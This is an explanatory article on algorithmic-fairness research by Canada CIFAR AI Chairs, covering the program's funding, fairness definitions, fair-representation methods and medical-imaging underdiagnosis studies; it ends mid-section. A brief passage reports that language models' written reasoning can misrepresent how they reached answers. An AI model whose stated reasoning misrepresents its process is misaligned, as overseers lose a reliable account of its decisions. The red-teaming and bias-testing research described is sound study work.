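# Fairness and ethics research by Canada CIFAR AI Chairs

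## The Chairs program and the meanings of fairness, 2017 to 2021

The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs are awards for artificial intelligence (AI) researchers at Canadian universities and hospitals. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organization in Toronto, runs the program for the federal government and named the first Chairs in December 2018. Most Chairs work on machine learning itself or apply it to fields like medicine, robotics and language. A few study algorithmic fairness, which concerns whether software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a medical test treats some groups of people worse than others, and what its designers could do about it. Ethics was one of the goals of the national strategy that pays for the Chairs, although in the early years CIFAR mostly pursued that goal outside the Chairs program.

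### What a Chair is and who pays

A Chair is a title and a grant, usually for five years, and CIFAR can renew it. The holder gets up to 1 million Canadian dollars, according to *CIFAR expands Canada CIFAR AI Chairs Program to 46* (Davidson, 2019). The money covers direct research costs, such as equipment and graduate students' salaries, and a personal stipend, according to *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs* (Mann, 2018).

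Every Chair belongs to one of three AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or the Vector Institute in Toronto. Only the institutes can nominate Chairs, so a university that wants one for a professor must first persuade an institute. An international committee of scientists then reviews the nominations and makes recommendations to CIFAR's board. According to CIFAR's web page *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, as it stood in September 2018, a nominee should be a leader in AI research, or early in a career and likely to become one, with expertise that fits the institute's research priorities. The page also lists the eight committee members, who came from computing, neuroscience and the leadership of universities and research bodies. One of them, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, but the committee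 had no philosopher, lawyer or social scientist. The published criteria reserved no places for fairness research, though someone who studied it could become a Chair if an institute rated the work highly enough.

Nearly all the money is federal and comes from the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which the government announced in its 2017 budget with $125 million and asked CIFAR to lead. According to an evaluation by the federal industry department (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, or ISED), the department funds this work through a contribution agreement separate from CIFAR's core activities. Mann put the amount for recruiting and keeping researchers, including the Chairs, at $86.5 million, more than two thirds of the total. The rest was for the institutes, national training and meetings, and work on AI's social effects.

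The University of Toronto's *Canada's AI Ecosystem* lists $44 million each for the Vector Institute and Mila, $28.6 million for Amii and $86.5 million for the Chairs. These figures total $203.1 million, which exceeds the $125 million budget, presumably because the institutes' figures include part of the Chairs' money. The program also had a little corporate funding. Two of the Chairs named in December 2019, Siva Reddy and Pierre-Luc Bacon, hold the title "Facebook CIFAR AI Chair" under a US$2.625 million partnership with the company. Davidson (2019), in *Canada's top international AI talent grows to 80*, promised them "total research independence".

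The program spent so much on individual researchers because its planners feared losing them. Elissa Strome, who directed the strategy at CIFAR, told Mann that the planners had worried about American technology companies hiring away Canada's researchers. A program with that purpose will select people for their scientific reputation, whatever else its funders hope to get from it.

### Ethics beside the Chairs

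The government's first case for the strategy was economic. In March 2017 the finance minister, Bill Morneau, promoted it at the launch of the Vector Institute. The news release for the occasion, Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is about jobs, skills and investment and does not contain the word "ethics".

By September 2018, CIFAR's strategy page listed four goals. The first was to increase the number of outstanding AI researchers and skilled graduates in Canada. Two others were to link centres of scientific excellence in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto and to support a national research community. The remaining goal was "global thought leadership on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications" of advances in AI.

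Thought leadership is a vague promise, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking it. On the same page, CIFAR listed five results it expected over five years, none of them about ethics: a stronger international profile, more productive research, more collaboration, more talent in Canada, and more discoveries turned into social and economic benefits. CIFAR and the consulting firm Accenture later assessed the strategy. Their *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy Impact Assessment Report* (Chowdhury, Hakim and colleagues, 2020) lists almost the same five items as the strategy's aims. It also has a separate section on responsible AI, much of it about declarations, international partnerships and government councils.

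CIFAR pursued the ethical goal through its AI & Society program, which it started in 2017. The program paid for groups of experts to meet and then write for policymakers and the public. In October 2018, CIFAR announced the first four teams, which shared $270,000 (CIFAR, 2018). One team worked on the regulation of military AI, and another on the effects of online algorithms on children, especially poor children. The third worked on Indigenous approaches to AI, and the fourth on information systems and democracy.

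For the second round, CIFAR joined with the French National Centre for Scientific Research and the funding body UK Research and Innovation. CIFAR's *Canada, France and the UK join forces* (2018) called for up to nine workshops, and the partners chose eight. Each could receive up to $50,000, for a total of $400,000 (Farrow, 2019, *Canada, France, UK launch research workshops exploring societal implications of Artificial Intelligence*). The workshops' subjects ranged from future conflicts in the Arctic to public trust in AI systems and the practice of medicine.

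The two rounds total $670,000, some of it French and British money. That is less than 1 percent of the $86.5 million for recruiting and keeping researchers. The comparison is rough, because the $670,000 isn't the whole AI & Society budget and meetings cost less than laboratories.

The program also ran policy labs for public servants. In *AI Futures Policy Labs engage policy leaders*, Davidson (2019) counted 125 policymakers at sessions in five Canadian cities during 2018. Participants learned the basics of AI and then drafted policy for invented cases. In one, an app gave landlords risk scores for prospective tenants. In another, a predictive system took over part of the assessment of immigrants and visitors. Both cases involve fairness, but the labs treated them as matters for regulation and were not meant for building or testing scoring systems.

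Fairness as a technical subject came up in June 2018, in CIFAR's response to a French-Canadian plan for an international study group on AI. CIFAR (2018) described "Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in AI" as "an emerging area of strategic focus" for the strategy's National Program Activities, meaning summer schools, meetings and other shared events, rather than for the Chairs' research. Most of the examples it gave were courses, including a one-month lab on AI for social good and a two-week program for Grade 11 girls.

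The separation was never complete. Anna Goldenberg, a computer scientist in Toronto, was on the 2018 workshop team that studied children and inequality, and she became a Chair in December 2019. But her Chair and her workshop came from separate competitions with different judges.

### From "medical diagnosis" to "responsible AI"

When CIFAR (2018) introduced the first 29 Chairs that December, it listed natural language processing, image recognition, reinforcement learning, cryptography, convolutional networks and medical diagnosis as examples of their research. The announcement described workshops on AI's effects on society as another part of the strategy.

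A year later, Davidson announced 34 more Chairs, bringing the total to 80. The announcement listed "developing responsible and ethical AI technologies" among their research areas. One of the 34 was Marc-Antoine Dilhac of the philosophy department at the Université de Montréal. The others worked in computing, engineering, mathematics, linguistics and similar fields.

In CIFAR's impact report *AICan 2020* (2020), Strome described the 80 Chairs as including some of the world's leading "AI scientists and ethicists". Only one of the 34 newest Chairs was a philosopher, so the plural "ethicists" seems to overstate their number. The report has a better example of ethics within the program in Will Hamilton, a Chair at Mila who studied fairness as a computer science problem. He had developed a way to enforce fairness constraints on graph embeddings, which are numerical summaries of who or what is connected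 to whom in a network. Recommendation systems use these embeddings, and Hamilton's team had earlier found unfair biases in some of those systems, including biases based on race. A separate chapter covered the AI & Society program, which had 354 participants, ten events and workshops, and seven publications.

In January 2021 CIFAR named another 29 Chairs, bringing the total to more than 100. Davidson (2021), in *Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program surges past 100*, included a statement from the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, who presented the Chairs as evidence of Canada's "leadership in responsible AI, reflecting our values of human rights, inclusion and diversity". Champagne then mentioned start-ups and well-paying jobs, so the economic case from 2017 remained, but it now came second, at least in that statement.

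Although the wording had changed, the procedure in December 2019 was much the same, with institutes nominating candidates and international reviewers assessing them. The membership had changed somewhat, since the institutes had by then nominated a philosopher and several people with a record in fairness. But CIFAR and its partners did not always publicize that record. Richard Zemel had published on fair machine learning since 2012, yet the University of Toronto's *Four U of T computer science researchers named CIFAR AI Chairs* lists his work on unsupervised learning, ranking and recommendation, and image captioning, and does not mention fairness.

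Four of the Chairs have done much of the program's best-known work on fairness. CIFAR named Marzyeh Ghassemi, who works on machine learning for health, in the first cohort in December 2018. The University of Toronto's *Eight U of T researchers named AI chairs* lists Frank Rudzicz, who applies machine learning to language and speech in health care, in the same cohort, but CIFAR's biographical page *Frank Rudzicz* gives 2017 as the year of his appointment. Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, was among the Chairs announced in January 2021, although CIFAR's French-language page *Richard Zemel* gives 2019. Golnoosh Farnadi, who studies fairness in data-driven decisions, also became a Chair at Mila in the January 2021 round.

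The conflicting dates affect which papers count as work from someone's term as a Chair. The earlier year may be when funding began and the later one when CIFAR announced the appointment, but this is a guess. Whichever dates are right, all four appointments fall within the strategy's first phase, which ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* dates from 2017 to 2022, before the larger budget of the 2021 renewal had reshaped the program.

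### Three definitions of fairness

Testing a loan program for fairness, or training a fairer one, requires a definition of "fair" precise enough to check against numbers, although a policy workshop can make a lot of progress without one. Researchers have proposed many such definitions, and they conflict with one another. Three come up often in the work of these Chairs.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a bank for loans, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay. Group membership is a protected attribute, a trait such as sex or race on which the decision should not unfairly depend.

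**Demographic parity** holds when each group receives the favorable decision at the same rate. To check it, one only has to count approvals.

**Equalized odds** holds when all groups have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate. In this example, the true-positive rate is the loan approval rate among people who would repay, and the false-positive rate is the approval rate among people who would not.

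With a perfect predictor, the bank would approve exactly the people who would repay. That is 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, so demographic parity fails. Equalized odds holds, because in both groups everyone who would repay gets a loan and no one else does.

Suppose instead that the bank approves the best 35 applicants in each group. It still makes 70 loans, and demographic parity now holds, but both conditions of equalized odds fail. Only 35 of group A's 50 repayers get a loan, or 70 percent, while all 20 of group B's do. The bank also lends to 15 of the 80 people in group B who would not repay, but to none of the 50 in group A.

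Better software won't remove this conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. The group's approval rate is then

*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR.

If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by (0.5 − 0.2) × (TPR − FPR). The difference is zero only when TPR equals FPR, which means the bank approves people who would default at the same rate as people who would repay. Few banks would want this, since a lottery would achieve the same result.

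Which definition to prefer depends partly on why the groups differ. If group B repays less often because employers and lenders have treated it badly for decades, equalized odds allows the bank to pass on the effects of that treatment, and demographic parity is a way to counter them. But demographic parity also leaves the 15 extra borrowers in group B with debts they can't pay. It is also easy to satisfy in bad faith. The bank could choose carefully in group A and pick 35 people at random in group B, of whom about seven would repay. That would violate equalized odds, but testing for equalized odds relies on records of who repaid, and if those records are biased, so is the test.

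**Individual fairness** compares people instead of groups. It requires the bank to treat applicants similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. If "similar" means having the same prospect of repaying, the perfect predictor meets this requirement. The rule of 35 per group does not, since it turns away 15 people in group A who would repay and accepts everyone like them in group B. The difficulty is deciding who counts as similar. An applicant from group B may have a somewhat lower income than one from group A because of discrimination at work, and people who disagree about discrimination will disagree about whether the two are similar. Someone has to decide this before anyone can apply the test. In 2012, Zemel and four co-authors formalized the idea as a condition that takes the measure of similarity as given.

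Later results showed that fairness definitions can conflict even when none of them requires equal approval rates. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan studied risk scores that are calibrated in each group, meaning that 30 percent of people with a score of 30 percent repay, in A and B alike. They proved that such a score cannot also have the same average among repayers in both groups and among non-repayers in both groups, unless prediction is perfect or the groups repay at equal rates. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. If groups repay at different rates and prediction is imperfect, a lender cannot equalize both error rates and also the share of approved applicants who repay.

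The same bank might use a more realistic predictor that approves 80 percent of repayers and 20 percent of non-repayers in each group, so that equalized odds holds exactly. In group A it approves 40 repayers and 10 non-repayers, so 80 percent of the loans are repaid. In group B it approves 16 repayers and 16 non-repayers, so only half are repaid. A loan officer looking at the defaults could reasonably think the predictor too lenient toward group B, even though its error rates are the same for both groups. The bank could set a stricter standard for group B until 80 percent of those loans were repaid too, but it would then turn away more of the people in group B who would have repaid.

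## Richard Zemel: building fairness into what a model learns, 2012 to 2026

A bank that sets a stricter standard for group B corrects only one decision. If it later scores the same people for credit cards, or sells their records to an insurer, each new use needs its own correction. Richard Zemel's best-known work on fairness makes the correction earlier. Many machine learning systems turn a person's record into a list of numbers, called a representation, and predict from it. Zemel and several co-authors tried to learn representations that would keep later predictions fair, whoever made them and for whatever purpose.

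The papers that developed this approach came out between 2012 and 2018, when Zemel was a professor at the University of Toronto and not yet a Chair.

### Similar people, similar chances

The work began with online advertising. A tracking company was sorting visitors to a website into 66 market segments, and the lender Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show each visitor. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which they presented at a conference in 2012, wanted to prevent such a company from steering minorities toward worse offers while leaving it free to pursue its own aims. Their condition is

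D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them for the task, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1. M(x) is the set of probabilities the system gives to the possible outcomes for x, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. The formula means that two people's chances may differ by no more than the distance between them. For a yes-or-no loan decision, D can be the difference between two approval probabilities. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 percent chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60 and 80 percent.

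The condition uses probabilities because, without randomness, the bank would have to give the same answer to any two people less than 1 apart, and a chain of slightly different applicants would force it to treat nearly everyone alike. Treating everyone alike satisfies the condition but is useless to the bank, so Dwork and colleagues search for the rule that costs the bank least among those that satisfy the condition. A computer can do this search efficiently.

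As in the earlier loan example, the condition does not generally produce demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues proved that it does so only when the two groups, taken as wholes, are close under d.

All of this assumes that someone has supplied d. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organization would propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They conceded that access to such a measure was one of the most challenging parts of their framework. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) suggests comparing job applicants by education and job experience, but past discrimination can affect both. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) addresses the case where a designer can only sample d for some pairs of people. No method can then guarantee the condition for every pair, so the paper looks for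 a weaker guarantee that is still provable.

### Sorting people into prototypes

In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) tried to learn part of the distance metric d from data. They also wanted a method that worked for new applicants, since the earlier framework assigned probabilities only to people already in the data.

Their method places a number of prototypes, which are something like imaginary customers, among the real records. Each real person then gets a probability of landing on each prototype, and nearer prototypes get higher probabilities:

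P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v<sub>k</sub>)) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(−d(x, v<sub>j</sub>)),

where v<sub>k</sub> is prototype k and Z is the prototype on which person x lands. These probabilities replace the person's record. The fairness requirement is that both groups land on each prototype at the same average rate. If 12 percent of men land on prototype 3, then 12 percent of women must too.

Training adjusts the prototypes to make a three-part loss as small as possible:

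L = A<sub>z</sub>L<sub>z</sub> + A<sub>x</sub>L<sub>x</sub> + A<sub>y</sub>L<sub>y</sub>.

L<sub>z</sub> adds up the differences between the groups' average rates over all the prototypes. L<sub>x</sub> is the error in reconstructing people's original records from the prototypes, so minimizing it helps keep information. L<sub>y</sub> is the error in predicting the outcome, such as repayment. The designers set the balance between fairness and accuracy by choosing the weights A<sub>z</sub>, A<sub>x</sub> and A<sub>y</sub>.

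Each prototype also has a score between 0 and 1, and a person's predicted outcome is the average of these scores, weighted by the person's probabilities. If both groups have the same average probability for each prototype, their average predictions are therefore equal. For example, suppose there are two prototypes with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and both groups have an average probability of 0.4 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The average prediction in each group is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48.

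The method learns how much weight to give each attribute in d, and the weights can differ by group. Zemel and colleagues give the example of university admission, where economics grades might predict success in one community and sports in another. Learning the weights only partly solves the problem of supplying d, because they come from past outcomes, which may reflect discrimination.

They tested the method on three datasets:

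| Dataset | People | Prediction | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit | Age |
| Adult (US incomes) | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | Any days in hospital that year | Age over 65 |

Zemel and colleagues measured discrimination as the difference between the two groups' average predictions. On all three datasets, their method produced very low discrimination with fairly high accuracy, and overall it did better than two earlier fairness methods. They showed these results in bar charts without exact values, but reported that the largest difference between men and women on any prototype in the Adult data was 0.0027. In another test, they predicted age from a representation they had trained for predicting income. Compared with predicting age from the original data, accuracy fell by less than 7 percent and discrimination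 by more than 97 percent.

These results are weaker than they look, because the method only equalizes averages. Suppose every woman has a 50 percent probability of landing on some prototype, while half the men have a probability of 100 percent and the other half 0. Both groups average 50 percent, but a bank that approves everyone above 60 percent would accept half the men and no women.

The test for leftover information has the same weakness. Zemel and colleagues trained a predictor to guess the protected attribute from a weighted sum of the prototype probabilities, and its accuracy moved toward 50 percent. But when the groups' average probabilities match, no predictor of that form can beat always guessing the larger group. The researchers acknowledged that the result was specific to their way of predicting the attribute.

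### Training against an adversary

In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), Madras, Creager and colleagues, again including Zemel, used a more demanding check. In their system, an encoder turns a record into a representation, and a predictor estimates the outcome from it. A third network, the adversary, learns to guess the protected attribute from the same representation. An optional decoder reconstructs the original record, which helps preserve information for other uses.

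Training alternates between two steps. In one, the encoder and predictor change to improve the prediction and make the adversary's guesses worse. In the other, the adversary improves while everything else stays fixed.

The main theoretical contribution is the choice of the adversary's objective. For demographic parity, the adversary's score is the share of group A it identifies correctly, plus the same share for group B, minus 1. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect guessing scores 1.

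Suppose a bank approves 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. An adversary could guess A for everyone the bank approves and B for everyone else. It would correctly identify 50 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B, for a score of 0.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.3, which equals the difference in approval rates. The best possible adversary scores at least as high. So if the best adversary scores 0.05, no yes-or-no rule based on the representation can produce approval rates that differ by more than 5 percentage points, even if the company using it wants to discriminate.

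For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, and its score is calculated separately for repayers and non-repayers. The best score is then an upper limit on the sum of the differences in the two error rates.

On the Adult data, the adversary matched to a given fairness measure tended to give the best accuracy when unfairness by that measure was low. Results elsewhere were uneven, which Madras and colleagues attributed to unstable training. They also tested whether fairness carried over to new tasks. Using the health data, they trained an encoder with age, split at 70, as the protected attribute, then froze it and trained predictors with no fairness terms for ten medical conditions in insurance claims. Their method had the smallest equalized-odds gap of five methods on seven of the ten conditions, with a small loss of accuracy. Compared with a predictor trained directly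 on the original data, it reduced the gap from 0.419 to 0.199 for one condition but only from 0.020 to 0.019 for another.

### Can the information be recovered?

The guarantee holds for the best possible adversary, but training only produces a fairly good one. A different adversary may still recover information that the first one failed to detect.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much bias can remain after debiasing, although they studied words and not people. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers and pick up stereotypes from the text used to make them. Earlier researchers had measured a word's gender bias by its position along the line between "he" and "she". One debiasing method removed differences along this line after training, and another tried to concentrate gender in a single coordinate that users could drop.

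Both methods worked well by the earlier researchers' measure. Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest original bias and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict whether a word had originally leaned male or female. On the other 4,000, it was right 88.9 percent of the time after the first debiasing method and 96.5 percent after the second, compared with more than 98 percent without debiasing. The classifier could still do this because stereotyped words stay near one another. "Nurse" may no longer be close to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A program that screens résumés could learn to favor men from such words without using any explicitly gendered ones.

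Hila Gonen also became a Chair in 2026 (CIFAR, *Hila Gonen*). Gonen is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of British Columbia and is affiliated with Amii (UBC, 2026). The 2019 paper came from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, before the appointment.

Gonen and Goldberg tested two methods, neither of them Zemel's. Both targeted a single gender direction, whereas the adversary of Madras and colleagues can use any pattern it finds in the representation. Gonen and Goldberg wrote in a footnote that they expected similar results for another group's adversarial method for word embeddings, but they did not check.

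Madras and colleagues had also tested whether age could be recovered from their representation. A new network guessed patients' age group with 76.1 percent accuracy from the adversarially trained representation and 78.7 percent from an ordinary one. Always guessing the larger group gives about 74 percent. The adversary therefore removed roughly half of the age information this test could detect, and a stronger test might have detected more.

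Leftover information about group membership is also compatible, in principle, with some definitions of fairness. The perfect predictor from the earlier loan example satisfies equalized odds while approving 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. Guessing that approved applicants belong to A and rejected applicants to B would still be correct about 65 percent of the time. When groups differ in their outcomes, an accurate prediction carries some information about group membership.

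How serious the criticism is therefore depends on what a designer has promised. It is serious for a data seller who promises that no buyer can discriminate, because a buyer could exploit whatever information is left. It matters less to a hospital that wants equal error rates in one program, since the hospital can measure those directly.

### Passing a case to a person

A model with equal error rates may still lead to unfair outcomes if people make some of the decisions. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017; published 2018) studied a model that can either decide a case or pass it to a person.

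Earlier systems of this kind passed a case when they were unsure, and training charged them a fixed penalty for each pass. That amounts to assuming that the person is equally good at every case. In "learning to defer", the loss for each case is instead

(1 − s) × (the model's loss) + s × (the person's loss),

where s is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it decides. A further term penalizes differences between groups in the error rates of the whole system, including the person's decisions. If a doctor is worse than the model at spotting a rare type of melanoma, the model should decide those cases even when it is unsure. If the doctor is biased against some group, the model should pass fewer of that group's cases.

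The researchers had no suitable records of real decisions, so they simulated the person with a second model that had extra information. They used the health data and COMPAS, a dataset that records whether criminal defendants in the United States reoffended. One simulated person was accurate, another was strongly biased, and a third was unreliable for some people because the researchers flipped 30 percent of the decisions about younger defendants, or about men in the health data.

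With the accurate person and the biased person, learning to defer balanced accuracy and fairness better than the fixed penalty did. With the unreliable person, it passed on more of the cases that the person handled well, and the best combinations of model and person were more accurate than either alone. The most accurate combinations also did best for the subgroup with the lowest accuracy.

In the COMPAS experiment, however, the extra information given to the simulated judge was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which no real judge can know in advance. A real judge might also change behavior after learning which cases the model passes on. The experiments support the idea of training the model and the person as one system, but they can't show how much a court would gain from it.

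### The Chair and the move to Columbia

Sources date Zemel's Chair to either 2019 or 2021, so all four of these papers came before it. Madras and colleagues thanked CIFAR for support in the adversarial paper, but the money may have come through CIFAR's older research program on machine learning, to which Zemel also belonged. Some later fairness papers, including *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2020), fall between the two dates.

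Zemel was on leave from the University of Toronto in 2021–2022, according to his homepage there. He is now a professor at Columbia University in New York, where he directs an AI institute funded by the US National Science Foundation. His Columbia homepage and the Vector Institute both still listed the Chair in mid-2026. A five-year term from either date would normally have ended by early 2026, so he still holds the Chair only if CIFAR renewed or extended it.

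### Testing generative AI

Zemel's later fairness work deals with systems that generate text or images. These systems often don't make decisions, so there may be no approval or error rates to compare.

In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) use four experiments to argue that a company could pass a respectable fairness test and still discriminate. In their acknowledgments, they credit American military and science funding, not CIFAR.

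In one, they generated 250 résumés for a social work job and made four versions of each, changing only the name and email address to suggest a white, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicant. Five small language models summarized them. On a standard measure of overlap with a reference summary, scores barely differed between groups, and Llama-2-7B ranked best. But when another language model acted as the hiring manager and read Llama-2-7B's summaries, it chose white applicants for interviews at a rate 5 percent higher than Black or Hispanic applicants. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap was under 2 percent. Tests of the summaries' length, tone and use of certain keywords would have favored Gemma. When Llama-2-7B summarized the résumés without names and the researchers added the names afterward, the bias was much smaller, which suggests that most of it came from the summaries.

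Another experiment concerned red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output. Seven language models each wrote 1,000 question templates meant to draw out abuse of women, and the researchers put the questions to four chatbots. Llama3-8B looked worst overall, but a company that used only Mistral-7B to write the questions would have concluded that Llama3-8B was the best.

The other two experiments changed how the models were used. Gemma-2-2B gave toxic answers about gay people more often than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the hostile question came first, but less often when it followed an ordinary conversation about math or health. When the researchers raised a user-adjustable setting in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, its pictures of Latina women became far more sexualized, while those of white, Black and Asian women changed little.

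The hiring manager was simulated, so the 5 percent figure is weak evidence about real employers. The simulated experiments are still enough to show that a tester's reasonable choices can reverse a ranking.

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), again including Zemel, returned to correcting decisions in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*. A language model can answer a question many times, writing out its reasoning each time, with the final answer chosen by vote. This tends to improve accuracy, but it can also repeat a stereotype. The researchers trained a small model to score each step of reasoning for fairness and gave answers with fairer reasoning more weight in the vote. A temperature setting controls how much more. At a temperature of 0.2, for example, an answer whose reasoning has an average score of 0.9 counts about seven times as much as one with an average of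 0.5.

GPT-4o-mini labeled each of the 255,000 reasoning steps in the training data as biased or unbiased. Its labels matched those of human checkers, three of the paper's authors, 75 percent of the time, while the checkers agreed with one another 88 percent of the time. On the COMPAS data, the method reduced the difference in false-positive rates between Black and white defendants by 25 to 75 percent without losing accuracy. It reduced gender gaps in a job-screening task by more than 20 percent.

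Unlike the representation methods, this one removes no information about the person. It relies on bias being visible in the model's written reasoning, but Hall and colleagues cite evidence that such reasoning often misrepresents how a model reached its answer. The smaller gaps in the final decisions show that the scores detect some bias, but they would miss a model that discriminates without writing anything objectionable.

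Zemel's homepage lists five papers for 2026, none with fairness in the title. Their topics include memory, calibration and how to order training problems. The page lists algorithmic fairness under "other interests".

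## Marzyeh Ghassemi and Frank Rudzicz: measuring unequal care, 2018 to 2026

Marzyeh Ghassemi's research group studies how medical AI treats different patients. Most of Zemel's methods assume that recorded outcomes, such as who repaid a loan, are correct, but medical records are less reliable, which complicates much of Ghassemi's work. A record of good health usually means that a doctor found nothing wrong, and doctors miss disease more often in some groups than in others.

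Ghassemi became a Chair in 2018 at the Vector Institute and joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in July 2021. In November 2022, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) still listed "CIFAR AI Chair, Vector Institute" among its affiliations, evidently for Ghassemi. By July 2026, CIFAR's list of Chairs no longer included Ghassemi, although some MIT pages still gave the title. A normal five-year term would have ended in late 2023. The studies of underdiagnosis, race recognition and emergency advice came out before then, and the work on moving models between hospitals and on language models followed.

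### Sick patients reported as healthy

Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari led the underdiagnosis study as a postdoctoral fellow at the Vector Institute and the University of Toronto. Werb's *Computer scientist investigates fairness in healthcare and imaging diagnostics* reports that Seyyed-Kalantari turned to the subject after a misdiagnosis that took two years to resolve. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a standard image-recognition network on chest X-rays from three American sources: a Boston hospital, Stanford Hospital and the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda. They trained it on each source separately and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. The network received only the images, not the patients' race, sex, age or insurance.

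One of its tasks was to predict the label "no finding", which means that none of the listed diseases is present. The underdiagnosis rate for a group *s* is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, *s*),

where Y is the label in the data, Ŷ is the model's answer, and 1 stands for "no finding". It is the share of the group's sick patients whom the model reports as healthy. In the terms of equalized odds, this is the false-positive rate, with "healthy" as the positive answer.

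In the Boston data, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The article gives the rates in charts, not in its text.

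The Stanford data and the combined data also showed the highest rates among women and younger patients, but neither could be broken down by race or insurance. In the NIH data, men and people over 80 had the highest rates instead, but the test set had only 37 relevant images of people over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups for whom the network missed more disease generally had fewer false alarms, so its errors leaned toward labelling them healthy. If the network were just worse at reading these groups' X-rays, it should have made more errors of both kinds, missing disease and also reporting it in healthy people.

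The ranking of the groups changed with the measure. Among patients whom the model reported as healthy, the share who were actually ill was lower for women than for men, and for young people than for old people. This is the kind of conflict that Chouldechova's theorem predicts. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues preferred the underdiagnosis rate because a hospital might use the model to sort patients by urgency. A sick person reported as healthy would then go to the back of the line, while someone with the wrong disease label would still see a doctor, who might notice the mistake.

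### Biased models or biased labels

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that the experiment could not show where the differences came from, but they did not defend the models as fair.

One possible source of the disparity is that disease is more common in some groups. In the Stanford data, "no finding" applied to 9 percent of Black women over 40 and 21 percent of those under 40. Suppose an ambiguous X-ray has features four times as common in healthy people as in sick people. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the patient is healthy is about 28 percent for a woman in the older group and 52 percent for one in the younger group. A network that can estimate age from the image will learn this difference. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used a single cutoff for everyone, and with a cutoff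 of, say, 40 percent, the network would report only the younger woman as healthy. Over many patients, younger women would then have more missed disease and fewer false alarms, as in the study, and this could happen even if no X-rays were mislabeled. A hospital could correct for it by reweighting the training data or adjusting the cutoffs.

Mislabeling is harder to correct. Software had produced the labels by reading radiologists' reports. If radiologists miss disease more often in Black patients, a network trained on their reports may learn to miss it too. The test images came from the same records, so the test would count those misses as correct and give a worse score to a network that caught the disease. The software also made errors. Its "no finding" labels in the Stanford data had scored only 0.76 against radiologists' labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Bernhardt and colleagues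 thought relabeling the images was the best remedy, and perhaps the only one. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, also objected to the study.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already conceded in the original article that their labels might be biased and that the labeling software might work less well for some groups. They answered that the network's misses add to the doctors', because when the report records a disease and the network outputs "no finding", the network has missed a patient whom the radiologist caught. They also wanted equal underdiagnosis rates even where disease rates differ, since a missed patient suffers the same harm either way. They distrusted separate cutoffs because these require knowing each patient's group and are hard to estimate for small groups.

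This is a good reason for a hospital to check such a network before using it. But it doesn't establish the causes, which a hospital would need to know to choose between changing the cutoff and paying radiologists to relabel the images.

The problem persists in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, tested a model that learns from images and text together. In the Boston data, the model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points.

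### Reading race from an X-ray

The underdiagnosis results puzzled radiologists, who often don't know a patient's race when they read an image. The network was not given this information either. Seyyed-Kalantari told Werb that radiologists asked, "How can we be unfair to a patient that we have never seen?"

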